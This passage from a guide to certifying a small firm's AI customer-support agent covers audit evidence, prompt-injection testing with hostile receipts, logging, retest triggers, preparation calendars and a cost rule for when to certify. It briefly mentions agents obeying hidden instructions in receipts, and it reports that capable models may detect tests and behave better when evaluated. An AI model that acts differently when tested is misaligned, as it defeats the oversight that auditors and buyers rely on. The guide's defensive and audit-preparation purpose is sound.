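Pellworth should fix the riskiest gaps early, along with any control that needs time to build up evidence. An engineer might build the daily limit in two days, but the auditor will want weeks of records showing that it works. A policy takes longer to write but is complete on the day management approves it, so Pellworth should build the limit before it refines the policy. Each repair needs an owner, a due date and a check after release to confirm that it solved the problem.

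### Good and poor evidence for five controls

A policy is evidence only of what Pellworth intends to do. For each requirement, HITRUST's assessors examine the policy and the procedure, whether the company has put them into practice, how it measures the results, and how it deals with the problems it finds.

| Control | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of model changes | For each release, the model version, the test results for that version and the name of the person who approved it beforehand | A signed policy that all changes need approval |
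| Limits on the agent's tools | The live settings, which name each permitted tool, and a log of the agent trying a forbidden one and failing | A spreadsheet of approved tools that no software enforces |
| Adversarial test results | A dated report with the agent's version, the number and kinds of attacks, the failures, the repairs and a retest with new attacks | "Passed security testing", with no version or numbers |
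| Logs of agent actions | Entries from an ordinary day from which a stranger can reconstruct one reversal | A screenshot of the logging software's settings |
| Incident response | Notes from an exercise, with times, mistakes and the changes that followed | A plan whose main contact left last year |

Auditors often start by asking for the change management policy. Richards's *ER-32 Pre-Kickoff*, a sample evidence request from the compliance company Thoropass, asks for evidence of how a company documents, tests, reviews and approves changes. Auditors then pick a sample of releases and look for their records. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the sample includes new instructions to the agent as well as new models. Kovrr's *Change control for AI records that survive an audit*, a vendor's blog post, recommends recording the model's version and supplier, the approver's name, and whether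 the change fell within limits approved in advance. It also points out that a test result that doesn't identify a version isn't evidence about the version now in use.

The auditor also needs to sample from a complete list of changes. If Pellworth makes 120 changes and skips the approval for six, its approval system contains 114 tickets, all of them approved. An auditor who samples from those tickets will never find the six unapproved changes. Pellworth should provide the list of releases from its deployment software, and match each release to its ticket before the auditor does.

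*Agent Safety*, Awesome Copilot's guide for programmers, contrasts settings that name the permitted tools and cap the number of calls with one that allows every tool. AWS warns against keeping the register of tools as a document while agents keep finding and using unreviewed tools. It also criticises companies that limit call rates only to save money, because the same limit can stop a hijacked agent before it does much damage. Pellworth can show that its limit works by having a test agent request a fifth reversal and saving the refusal.

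myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of an AIUC-1 requirement, shows what a quarterly test report has to contain: the risks tested, the method, the findings, and the repairs with their deadlines. The company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. Pellworth should run its own tests in between and keep the failures on file. For most controls, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines have auditors review the company's tests, but on keeping users' text separate from the agent's instructions they tell auditors to try to break through themselves. Pellworth should have tried the same attacks before they arrive.

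According to HITRUST, a log entry for an AI system should contain the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the source of the request and the model version. An agent's log should also record each tool call and whether the software allowed it. Otherwise, the log could show a message about a refund but not the four reversals behind it. AIUC-1 may require less. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, typical evidence can include a screenshot of the logging settings, and protection against tampering is optional. The screenshot might satisfy the auditor, but the bank would learn more from a few real entries.

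HITRUST expects a company to update its incident plans to cover attacks on AI, include such attacks in exercises, record the incidents it has had, and feed its AI systems' logs and alerts into its ordinary monitoring. Suppose Pellworth rehearses a Friday afternoon on which the bank reports 60 unusual reversals, and it takes 50 minutes to find someone who can switch off the reversal tool. Despite the delay, the exercise is good evidence if Pellworth then gives two more people access and repeats it. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends involving suppliers, which would test whether Pellworth can reach the developer during an incident.

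### A rented model that changes without notice

Ordinary change procedures may miss a change that a supplier makes on its own servers. The *Change Management Policy* that the software company GitLab publishes online covers vendor-supplied changes "not managed by the vendor". That wording fits a patch that GitLab's staff install themselves, but it may not cover an update to a hosted model, although GitLab may deal with such updates elsewhere. If Pellworth copies a policy like this, it should add a sentence that treats any change to the rented model as Pellworth's own.

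Pellworth's best protection is to use a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and to test the next version before switching. Fixed versions expire, so the register should include the current version's expiry date. Pellworth should also ask for a notice period in the contract. Thirty days would give it time to run its tests and warn the bank.

Pellworth also needs an alarm in case the notice never comes. Every night, it could send the agent the same 200 messages, some of them hostile, and compare the results with a baseline. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines describe a baseline that covers the model's version and settings, the instructions, the safeguards and the performance measures. Auditors may feed in deliberately bad answers to see whether anyone gets an alert. Pellworth can rehearse this by running a test copy of the agent on an older model. If the alarm goes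 off in real use, Pellworth can switch off reversals until someone retests the agent, and let it keep answering questions in the meantime.

If a developer offers neither a fixed version nor notice, Pellworth has only the alarm. Pellworth should then either tell the bank and give the agent less power, or look for another developer.

### A system whose answers vary

A language model can answer the same message differently on two occasions, so a single test proves little. If the agent obeys the instructions in a particular receipt 5% of the time, Pellworth has to send that receipt about 60 times to cut the chance of missing the weakness to 5%. Pellworth should therefore repeat each test and decide beforehand how many failures it will accept.

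Pellworth needs to test with a variety of receipts and also repeat some of them, with more repeats for attacks that could move money. Sending 30 receipts ten times each makes 300 attempts, the same as sending 300 different receipts once, but it covers only 30 ideas an attacker might have.

Pellworth also has to distinguish real changes from chance. Suppose the agent failed two of 300 tests before an update and six of 300 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would turn up about one time in seven. This evidence isn't enough to call the update harmful or safe, so Pellworth should run more tests, especially of the kinds of attack that succeeded.

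An auditor can't expect to reproduce the exact answer a model gave in June, so Pellworth should save the full test records, including the model's settings. The auditor can then read what happened and check whether a new round of tests gives a similar failure rate.

### Logs that hold personal data

HITRUST's requirement to log exact inputs and outputs is in tension with the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, which include a check that input logs don't capture sensitive personal data unless the AI needs it and the company protects it. A customer who disputes a charge may mention an illness or paste in a card number. If Pellworth keeps everything, thieves have a second place to steal this data, but if it deletes too much, nobody can investigate an attack.

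The two are compatible, because HITRUST also expects a company to sanitise its logs according to its own policy. Pellworth could keep two records. The working log would replace names and account numbers with codes, and keep the time, tool, amount, decision and model version. The same customer should always get the same code, or the four $50 reversals would appear to belong to four different people. A second, encrypted store would hold the original messages for a shorter time, and staff would need a recorded reason to open it. The Cloud Security Alliance advises against giving developers standing access to live logs.

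The masking software needs its own test, because if it strips out invisible text to tidy a receipt, it will destroy the hidden instruction that investigators need to see.

How long Pellworth should keep records depends on the audit as well as on privacy. If it deletes original messages after 90 days and the auditor comes ten months after an incident, only the working log remains. Pellworth should therefore keep the log at least until the next yearly audit and copy the messages from any real incident into the incident file. It should agree on these periods with the bank, whose customers wrote the messages.

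### Updates faster than the audit cycle

If Pellworth releases a new version of its agent every week, about 52 versions will go live between two yearly audits. No auditor will examine each one, but the auditor can check that every version must pass the same test before release. Pellworth can make this easy by running the test automatically and blocking any version that fails.

Pellworth also needs to decide in advance which changes can go through the gate without further discussion. For example, it could approve all edits to the agent's wording, as long as the tests pass and the limits on money and access don't change. Anything else would need a new risk assessment and a named approver. Pellworth should review the changes approved this way every few months, because engineers in a hurry will be tempted to describe a large change as a wording edit.

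### What should trigger a retest

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines don't define which changes are significant enough for a new assessment, so Pellworth has to write its own rule. This rule is a judgement based on what an attacker could do after each change.

| Change | What Pellworth should test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the rented one | Everything, before use if the version is fixed and at once if it isn't |
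| A new tool, wider access or a higher limit | Every attack that could reach the tool, and chains of permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one |
| A new kind of input, such as photographs or another language | Attacks in that form |
| New instructions or filters | The nightly tests, or everything if the change affects money or access |
| A retrained sorting model | The new training data for signs of poisoning, and both models on the same messages |
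| A new attack in the news, or an incident at Pellworth | That attack and variations on it |
| An alarm from the nightly tests | Everything, with reversals switched off |
| A new colour for the chat window | Nothing |

A new tool may also take the agent outside the certified scope, so Pellworth should tell the certification body and the bank about it. An AIUC-1 certificate would add quarterly tests by outsiders, but Pellworth shouldn't wait until then to test its changes. If it adds a tool a week after one test, the agent could run for almost three months before outsiders test it again.

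### A calendar in months and staff days

Little has been published about the experience of preparing for an AI certificate, so a schedule has to rest on estimates. Writing 30 policies and registers in four months means finishing nearly two a week. A company with older policies to adapt could keep that pace, but one starting from nothing would have little time to follow its new policies before the auditor arrived. Pellworth has one agent and one small model, so it can probably manage with fewer documents.

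The estimates below are illustrative and assume the narrow scope described above. The company starting from nothing also has to introduce ordinary security controls, such as regular checks of access rights, but doesn't apply for ISO/IEC 27001 certification at the same time.

| Work | Holds ISO/IEC 27001: months | Staff days | Starts from nothing: months | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | 1 | 6 | 1–2 | 12 |
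| Impact and risk assessments | 1–2 | 8 | 2–3 | 15 |
| Comparison with requirements, and owners | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Fixing gaps | 2–4 | 30 | 4–7 | 90 |
| Collecting evidence while the controls run | 3–5 | 10 | 6–10 | 25 |
| Internal audit and management review | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Both stages of the certification audit | 6 | 9 | 11–12 | 14 |
| Total | 6 months | 75 | 12 months | 180 |

In the shorter version, the person who runs the project does perhaps 35 of the 75 days of work, engineers do 25, support staff 8 and directors 7. The engineers' days are the hardest to find, because most of them come between the second and fourth months and the same engineers build the product. In the longer version, half of the work is fixing gaps. Keeping a month or two in reserve would be sensible, since the certification body has to review the fix for any major nonconformity before it grants the certificate.

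More staff could shorten the repairs but not the period in which the controls have to run. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, newer sellers of compliance software promised to do months of work in days. Their software can save days on screenshots and templates, but a control that Pellworth switched on last Thursday has only a few days of records.

Manimbo and Sigman suggest organising staff interviews around people instead of controls to save time. An engineer who manages access, releases and logs can then answer questions about all three in one meeting.

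Reliable prices for preparation are harder to find than advice, so Pellworth can make its own estimate by multiplying the staff days by its salary costs and asking two or three certification bodies to quote their audit days and daily rate separately. It should ask for these quotes in the second month, even though it signs the contract later, because good auditors may be unavailable at short notice. It should prefer a body whose accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, and ask whether the lead auditor has ever audited an AI agent. It should also check that the bank will accept a certificate from that body.

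The last three rows of the shorter calendar total 26 days and correspond to the staff time for gathering evidence in the earlier example of certificate costs. Most of the other 49 days go to building the management system, and Pellworth won't have to repeat most of that work in later years.

### An internal audit in a company of forty

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* say assessors should be independent of the teams that build and run the system. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company describes a fuller arrangement for financial institutions, in which the system's owner makes the case for it, a separate function challenges that case, and internal audit then reviews the governance and controls.

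With forty people, Pellworth can't staff all of that. An engineer from another team could challenge the test plan, and the finance manager could run the audit after a short course, with a hired specialist helping her on the technical parts. The specialist shouldn't be the consultant who designed the management system.

The finance manager can find problems without understanding language models. She can pick ten reversals from the live system and ask for the customer's message, the model version, the test report for that version and the name of whoever approved it. If she can't trace three of the ten, Pellworth has found a serious gap a month before the certification body would have. Pellworth should correct the cause and keep her finding in the file, because an auditor is likely to trust an internal audit with three findings more than one with none.

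### What commonly goes wrong

Companies often cut a risky system from the audit's scope late in the project because that is the quickest way to get rid of a problem. Suppose that in the fifth month Pellworth's agent still follows malicious instructions in too many receipts, and somebody suggests certifying only the version that answers questions and adding reversals next year. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover the version the bank is buying, which reverses charges. Pellworth can guard against this by requiring the head of sales, who knows what customers have been promised, to approve any cut to the scope. If Pellworth does make the cut, it should tell the bank before the bank reads the certificate.

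Policies that nobody follows often come from templates written for larger companies. A template may require a committee to approve every change. If Pellworth's committee meets once a month and its engineers release three changes a week, about 13 changes will be waiting at each meeting. The engineers will soon release changes without approval, and Pellworth will have created a new nonconformity. It would do better to write down how its engineers approve changes now, and then strengthen the weak points.

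Companies also produce evidence just before the audit. In an extreme case, Delve allegedly supplied ready-made board minutes. Delve denies the allegations and, according to IANS, calls its materials standard templates. A template is harmless if the company fills it in from its own records, but one that comes already filled in with events that never happened is fabricated evidence.

A manager at Pellworth might realise that nobody reviewed the agent's access rights in the spring, and ask a colleague to sign a form dated April. An auditor may notice from the file's creation date. Pellworth should do the review now, date it truthfully and record that it missed the spring one. This would probably lead to a minor nonconformity, which it can fix with a plan. If it falsifies the date, it could lose the certificate and the bank's trust.

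Finally, an adviser who also audits will be checking their own work. Advising and auditing can be hard to tell apart, because auditors are supposed to point out gaps. Sensiba tells AIUC-1 applicants that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. An auditor who tells Pellworth that its reversal limit has no daily total is reporting a finding. If the same auditor then designs the daily total and later judges whether it is good enough, Pellworth loses the independent check. It should hire its adviser and its auditor separately, and ask each whether the other pays them for referrals.

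## Deciding when to start

Pellworth's preparation takes about six months, or twelve for a company that starts from nothing, but these durations don't determine when to begin. Deciding when to get certified involves three decisions: when to build the controls, when to collect evidence that they work, and when to pay for a certificate.

### Build, collect, pay

Controls protect a company whether or not anyone audits them. Pellworth needs its daily limit on reversals as soon as the agent can reverse real charges, even if no bank ever asks for a certificate.

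Evidence takes little effort to collect, but a company can't collect it retroactively. If Pellworth starts saving release approvals and nightly test results in January, it will have six months of them by July, but if it starts in June, it will have one month, however much it pays its consultants. Most of these records would interest any auditor, so Pellworth can start before it has chosen a scheme.

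A certificate earns money only when buyers look at it. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), which covers Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001, describes a certificate as a badge that a company can show in public. Other security spending may do more good but doesn't provide a badge. A certificate costs money every year, so a company that gets one a year before its buyers care wastes a year's fees.

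### A rule for when to pay

Suppose that having the certificate a year too early costs a company *K* dollars and having it a year too late costs *L*. Let *p* be the chance that buyers start to require it in that year. If the company certifies now, it loses *K* when nobody asks, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*K*. If it waits, it loses *L* when buyers do ask, so its expected loss is *pL*. Certifying now is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which rearranges to:

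*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

For example, a company's certificate costs $100,000 a year, including staff time, and the contracts that might require it would bring in $500,000 a year before that cost. Certifying too early wastes $100,000, while certifying too late loses $500,000 but saves the $100,000, so *L* is $400,000. The threshold is 100,000 / 500,000, or 20%. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance of demand, the expected loss is $70,000 for certifying now and $120,000 for waiting, so it should certify now. At 10%, the expected losses are $90,000 and $40,000, so it should wait.

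A company deciding when to start should estimate demand for the certificate from the date it would be ready. If preparation and the audit take nine months, a company that starts in December 2026 needs an estimate of demand from September 2027 onwards.

The rule changes if there is a chance, *q*, that buyers will settle on a different certificate. The company would then have spent *K* and still be late, so the chance that buyers ask for this particular certificate, *p*(1 − *q*), must exceed the threshold. If *q* is 30%, the company needs a 29% chance of demand instead of 20%.

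A shortage of auditors, by contrast, favors starting early. If a company that waits has to queue for another six months once buyers start asking for certification, it loses another half-year of profit and *L* rises to $600,000.

| Situation | *K* | *L* | Chance that buyers choose another scheme | Certify now if the chance of demand exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100,000 | $400,000 | 0% | 20% |
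| The scheme may lose out | $100,000 | $400,000 | 30% | 29% |
| Late applicants queue for six months | $100,000 | $600,000 | 0% | 14% |
| Both | $100,000 | $600,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Existing records halve the cost | $50,000 | $450,000 | 0% | 10% |

Having too few assessors can also make demand for certification less likely to arrive on time. The Pentagon cited a shortage of assessors as a reason for suspending CMMC's outside assessments, so a supplier that hurried to beat the queue did so earlier than it needed to.

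The hardest number to find is *p*, and Pellworth's own sales records are the best source for it. Pellworth can check how many questionnaires mention an AI certificate, which one they name, and whether the buyer insists on it. It should then multiply each buyer's chance of requiring a certificate by the profit at stake and add the results. Ten banks worth $50,000 each, with a 5% chance apiece, come to $25,000 a year, which wouldn't justify a certificate that costs $100,000. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will require a certificate, but Pellworth shouldn't apply that figure to the profit from all ten, because losing one bank costs far less than losing ten.

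### Counting back from a date

A buyer may set the deadline. For example, a European bank might require its suppliers to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by 2 December 2027, when the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin, even though the law doesn't require the certificate. A supplier can then count back from that date, using the preparation calendar, to find the latest day it can start.

| Counting back | Starts from nothing | Holds ISO/IEC 27001 |
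|---|---|---|
| Certificate in hand | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Two months in reserve to fix major findings | Early October 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| Three months in the auditor's queue | Early July 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| Preparation and audit, 12 or 6 months | Early July 2026 | Early January 2027 |

The three months for the queue are an assumption, which a company should replace with what certification bodies tell it when they quote.

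A company that starts from nothing in December 2026 is already five months late. It could book the auditor at once and prepare while it waits, but it would still use up the whole reserve. A single major nonconformity could then make it miss the deadline. The company would be wise to ask the bank now whether a completed stage 1 audit and a booked stage 2 would be enough.

The company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can build its missing controls from January, collect records from about March and wait until June to sign the auditor's contract. Waiting helps because deadlines slip, as the EU's own did. If the bank drops its requirement in May, the company keeps its controls and records and saves the audit fee. The late starter has to commit to the auditor before it knows whether the date will hold.

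### Arguments for going early and for waiting

In the earlier illustration of a new certificate with few holders, a certified vendor was 91% likely to be sound, while a vendor without the certificate was still about as likely to be sound as the average vendor. A strict certificate therefore helps its early holders a lot without doing much harm to vendors that lack it. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that an early adopter can frame the security conversation with buyers even before they ask for the certificate. Pellworth could teach the bank to ask about hostile receipts, which Pellworth's rivals may not be ready to discuss.

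Companies that apply early also find auditors with time to spare, and may influence the standard. Influence is a weak reason to buy a certificate, though, because a company can take part in a consultation like the AICPA's on SOC 2 without one, and a company of forty people has little influence there.

The first reason to wait is that the tests may be unreliable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues support certification but warn that more capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and change their behaviour. They cite METR, an evaluation organisation that no longer considers capability tests before release enough to hold developers to account. If Pellworth's rented model treats an obviously hostile receipt as a test, the agent may do better in the audit than against a real fraudster. Buyers who learn this later may discount every certificate that relied on such tests, including Pellworth's.

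Competing schemes are another reason to wait, because a company could choose the wrong one. Faveri and colleagues note that bodies writing AI rules must either copy existing texts, which entrenches them, or write new ones, which adds to the confusion. A text that others copy is therefore a safer choice. India and Europe have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as their own standard, while AIUC-1 depends on one young company, so AIUC-1 is probably riskier, though it covers more of the bank's questions about the agent.

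### What early adopters of older standards gained

Studies of older management standards give some evidence on timing. *A competitive advantage from the implementation timing of ISO management standards* (Su, Dhanorkar and Linderman, 2015) followed 101 listed American manufacturers that were certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, between 1995 and 2007. Because every firm in the sample was certified, the study could separate the effect of timing from the effect of certification. It scored each firm by how many years before or after its industry's average it was certified. The chip maker Xilinx, first certified in 2004, three years after its industry's average, scored −3. The study then compared firms' profits one and two years later, allowing for current profits, size, research spending and other factors.

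In highly competitive industries, certifying a year earlier than average was associated with a 7–10% higher return on assets and a 6–9% higher return on sales. These increases are relative, so a 4% return on assets would become about 4.3% or 4.4%. In less competitive industries, early certification made no significant difference to either measure. Su and colleagues suggest this is because where a few firms dominate, they watch each other closely and quickly match a competitor's move, but in a crowded market an early move can go unanswered for longer.

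Experience also mattered. Firms with a lot of experience of ISO 9001, the quality standard, gained from certifying early to ISO 14001, which has a similar structure. Firms with little experience did better by waiting, and those that certified early had the worst results. The first adopters had few guides or consultants to learn from, so they had to rely on what they already knew. The two findings conflict for a company that has no management system and sells into a crowded market, and the study doesn't settle what such a company should do.

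The study can't rule out that well-run firms both certified earlier and earned more. Its results held after an adjustment for which firms chose to certify at all, but that adjustment doesn't fully account for why some firms certified before others. The average firm in the study had revenue of about $8 billion, far more than Pellworth's.

Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, used US Food and Drug Administration inspections to measure how well medical-device plants complied with the agency's process rules, which is closer to what a bank wants to know. Plants that got an ISO 9000 certificate early complied better than similar plants without one. The gap was smaller for plants that certified late. One possible reason is that early adopters wanted to improve while later ones mainly wanted the certificate, which would fit what Edelman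 found among TRUSTe's members. Compliance also got worse in the years after certification, so a buyer shouldn't give an early adopter credit for long without fresh evidence.

Benner and Veloso, in *ISO 9000 practices and financial performance*, found that car-parts suppliers did not gain financially if they adopted ISO 9000 after most of their industry had. Adopting it late may still have been the right decision, because a supplier without a certificate that every rival holds could lose existing customers, even though the certificate would no longer bring in new ones.

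Certification also takes time to pay off. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, matched 554 listed manufacturers with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been similar in size, profitability or both. Three years after their first certificate, the certified firms were doing significantly better under every matching method. Earlier results depended on the method. A start-up with enough money for 18 months can't count on gains that may take three years to appear.

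*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices reacted positively to 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certificates. *Information security and value creation* (2022) linked the same standard to higher profitability and labour productivity, and partly to better sales, at 143 companies listed in the United States. These studies suggest that a security certificate can pay off, but they are less useful for deciding when to get one.

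All of this research concerns standards that succeeded. ISO 9000, for example, was in use at more than 560,000 sites by the end of 2001. Schemes that disappear leave few certified firms to study, so the measured gains of early adopters exclude firms that backed the wrong scheme. The research therefore describes the case where *q* is zero in the rule. Pellworth should allow for a higher *q* before expecting the same gains from AIUC-1.

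### How far the past is a guide

SOC 2 took around 11 years to go from its first criteria to wide use. If demand were equally likely to arrive in any year, an average wait of 11 years would mean a yearly chance of about 9%, below the 20% threshold, which corresponds to an average wait of five years. But a company's own customers may ask for certification much sooner than the wider market does, particularly if they are banks.

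Several factors should help AI certification spread faster than earlier certifications did. Corbett and colleagues point out that ISO 9000 was the first standard of its type, so many firms had to build and document a management system from scratch. Su and colleagues cite research showing that companies adopted ISO 14001 much faster than ISO 9001. In the preparation calendar, an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate more than halves the staff time needed for ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance staff, auditors and software sellers are also already in place, as they were when SOC 2 replaced SAS 70.

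Because AI changes quickly, new products and widely reported incidents may lead buyers to ask for proof sooner, but a certificate for an AI agent also goes out of date sooner. A company that has to retest after every model update pays more to stay certified, which raises *K*.

The lack of settled tests may slow the adoption of AI security certification. In 2011, an auditor could check access rights or backups with methods that auditors had used for years, but no public standard yet has an equivalent for prompt injection. Faveri and colleagues studied how nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web became interoperable, and one of their lessons is to agree on definitions and measurements early. AI security schemes have started issuing certificates before reaching that agreement. This could still work if the schemes converge on common tests, but buyers may hold back until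 they do.

Past delays varied too widely to give a value for *p*. In those cases, a customer or card network with the power to refuse business usually brought demand forward. A company will learn more by asking its five largest customers about their plans than by averaging old cases.

### Three organisations apply the rule

**A start-up selling to banks.** In the earlier example, Pellworth's certificate cost $30,000 a year and brought in $50,000 in extra profit. *K* is therefore $30,000 and *L* is $20,000, so the threshold is 60%, which is high because the certificate brings in little more than it costs. If the bank says a certificate is one of several kinds of proof it would accept, Pellworth should wait to apply and send its test results, its release records and a description of its limits. If the bank says it will reject suppliers without one, the chance is close to 100% and Pellworth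 should apply.

Pellworth could also reduce the cost of being late by asking the bank to sign now, with a clause requiring Pellworth to get the certificate within 12 months. If the bank agrees, Pellworth loses nothing by waiting for the signature before starting, and by then it knows that a customer wants the certificate. Growth also lowers the threshold, which falls to 20% once enough customers care about the certificate for it to bring in $150,000 a year.

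**A hospital buying AI.** A hospital that wants software to write up consultations has little reason to get certified itself, since few patients would choose a hospital for its certificate. It does have to decide when to demand a certificate from suppliers. Suppose only one of five vendors is certified and charges $60,000 a year more than the others, and a serious leak of patient records would cost the hospital $600,000. Then *K* is $60,000, *L* is $540,000 and the threshold is 10%.

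Here *p* is the chance that the certificate would prevent a leak. If an uncertified vendor has a 10% chance of a leak each year and a certified one has half that, *p* is 5%, so the hospital shouldn't insist on certification yet. It could give certified bidders extra points and ask all five for their test results. If most vendors already hold HITRUST certificates and the extra cost is only $20,000, the threshold drops to about 3% and the hospital should insist. The threshold would be lower still if the hospital values its patients' privacy at more than a leak would cost its budget. Whether or not it insists, it can list its AI systems and require notice of model changes in its contracts now.

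**A frontier developer** covered by Illinois's SB 315 can largely count on demand for an audit, because the law requires one every year from 2028. It still has to decide whether to pay for a rehearsal in 2027. Suppose a rehearsal costs $3 million, and having the official audit uncover a serious gap would cost $30 million more than paying for the rehearsal and finding the gap privately. The rehearsal is then worth paying for if the chance that it would find a serious gap is above about 9%. A developer that has never had an outsider check its safety framework can hardly put the chance lower than that.

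The rehearsal would be worth paying for even if lawmakers postponed the audits, because the gaps would exist anyway. It should happen early in 2027, since other developers will need the same few specialists late in the year.

Going first also gives a frontier developer far more influence than Pellworth could have. The first audits under SB 315 will probably shape what later auditors consider sufficient, and a developer that pays for them has an interest in keeping them narrow. Illinois officials could limit this influence by comparing the scope of the first few audits before one developer's version becomes the norm.
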